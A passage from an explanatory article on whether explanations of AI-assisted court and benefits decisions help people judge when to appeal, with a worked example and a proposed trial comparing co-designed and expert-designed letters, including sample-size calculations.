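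The rise in trust may benefit courts, as the researchers suggest, but it is not clear that the explanations helped people judge whether to appeal. No one can tell from a general account of how an AI works whether the ruling in her own case was wrong. Yet such an account lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for the more specific explanation. The researchers found that a feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but a polite explanation of a bad ruling could also raise trust. The press release doesn't mention whether the imaginary ruling was correct, or any group that received an empty explanation like those in the pension study. Such a group would have shown whether the content mattered.

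The number of appeals is a poor measure by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, and 100 of those rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60 per cent of the losers appeal, whether the ruling was right or wrong.

| | Appeals against wrong rulings (out of 100) | Appeals against correct rulings (out of 900) | All appeals | Share of appeals that are justified |
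|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |
| Explanation helps people judge their case | 70 | 380 | 450 | 16% |
| Explanation makes everyone less willing to appeal | 45 | 405 | 450 | 10% |

Both explanations cut appeals by a quarter. With the informative one, 160 people avoid a hopeless appeal and an additional ten challenge a wrong ruling. With the merely reassuring one, 15 people give up a valid complaint. A court could tell the two apart by recording how many appeals succeed. If explanations inform people, the success rate should rise and the number of successful appeals should not fall. This check works only if the judges who hear the appeals can recognise the mistakes.

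Even an unsuccessful appeal may be worth something to the person who brings it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons why contesting a decision can be valuable, which are that it corrects errors and that it respects people's dignity. If appeals matter for dignity, a court shouldn't count every appeal it avoids as a gain. It also shouldn't rely on ratings of fairness, which depend heavily on who won. In an experiment with 929 people on how AI allocates resources, Pfeuffer and co-authors found that a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of how fair and trustworthy people considered the system. The Dublin researchers avoided this problem by giving everyone an unfavourable ruling.

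### Has anyone compared the two ways of designing?

No published experiment appears to have directly compared explanations of an AI system designed with participants to explanations designed by experts alone. The practical case for participation currently rests on indirect evidence, such as the questions and barriers identified in workshops.

Existing studies usually stop at the design stage or lack a comparison group. *The AI-DEC* (2024) describes a set of cards that people use to choose an explanation's content, format and timing, and how they can respond to it. In design sessions with AI users, the researchers studied how well the cards worked and how to improve them, but they did not test the resulting explanations against experts' versions. The fitness app's testers did well, but nobody showed a comparison group an explanation that the company had written without users. The British government's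 evaluation of its algorithm records analysed the records themselves, so it can't show whether explanations shaped by participants work better.

Studies that compare explanations are often too small to support firm conclusions. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chatbot that answers questions about a model with a more traditional display of charts. Its results come from five people, because five of the ten recruited were excluded. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) criticises an earlier experiment for dividing 20 experts among ten conditions, when such a design needed several hundred participants.

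### A trial that could settle it

Suppose ten groups of applicants each design a benefits letter with professional help and make the final choices themselves. Ten teams of experts each design one too. The experts make every decision for their letters but may test drafts on applicants, because a real agency would consider that as a cheaper alternative to participatory design. All 20 teams have the same budget, the same information about the model and one page to fill. Before the trial, a developer checks that each letter accurately describes what the model does.

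The researchers then recruit new readers and assign each of them at random to one team's letter. Each reader gets two invented cases in random order, with a short file on the person's circumstances. In one case the flag is based on a wrong entry, and in the other it is correct. Readers rate the letter, answer questions about the model, and decide whether to object and on what grounds. Officials who don't know which team wrote the letter then rule on the objections. This measures all four outcomes, at least for invented cases. The case with the correct flag is needed because, without it, a letter that led every reader to object both times would get a perfect score for spotting errors.

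The number of readers depends on how large an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose half the readers of the experts' letters notice the wrong flag, and the researchers want to find out whether applicants' letters raise this to 60 per cent. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula represents these choices by the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

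(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384.2

Rounded up, that is 385 people in each group, or 770 in total. Workshops usually involve a few dozen people at most. With 20 people in each group, a trial would detect this improvement only about one time in ten. For a trial of that size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement, the proportion of readers who notice the error would have to rise from 50 to about 88 per cent.

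The 385 would be enough to compare two particular letters, but one good letter might reflect a talented group and reveal little about co-design in general. That is why the trial needs several teams on each side. It also needs more readers, because people who read the same letter tend to succeed or fail together. If letters made in the same way typically differ by five percentage points in how many readers notice the error, about 1 per cent of the variation between readers comes from the letter (0.05² ÷ 0.25 = 0.01). With 62 readers for each of the ten letters, the requirement becomes:

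385 × (1 + 61 × 0.01) ≈ 620 people in each group

If the letters differed by nine points instead, the trial would need at least 13 on each side rather than ten, no matter how many people read them. A small pilot could show how much the letters differ before anyone paid for 20 or more design teams.

Invented cases can't show how people behave when their own income is at stake, but an agency could test this by randomly assigning the competing letters to real applicants. It would later learn from its investigations which flags were wrong, and could count how many of those it had withdrawn after an objection. If one flag in ten rested on a wrong entry, the agency would have to send about 6,200 letters of each kind to include 620 wrong flags per kind. A single agency might need years to send that many, but several agencies with similar models could run the trial together.
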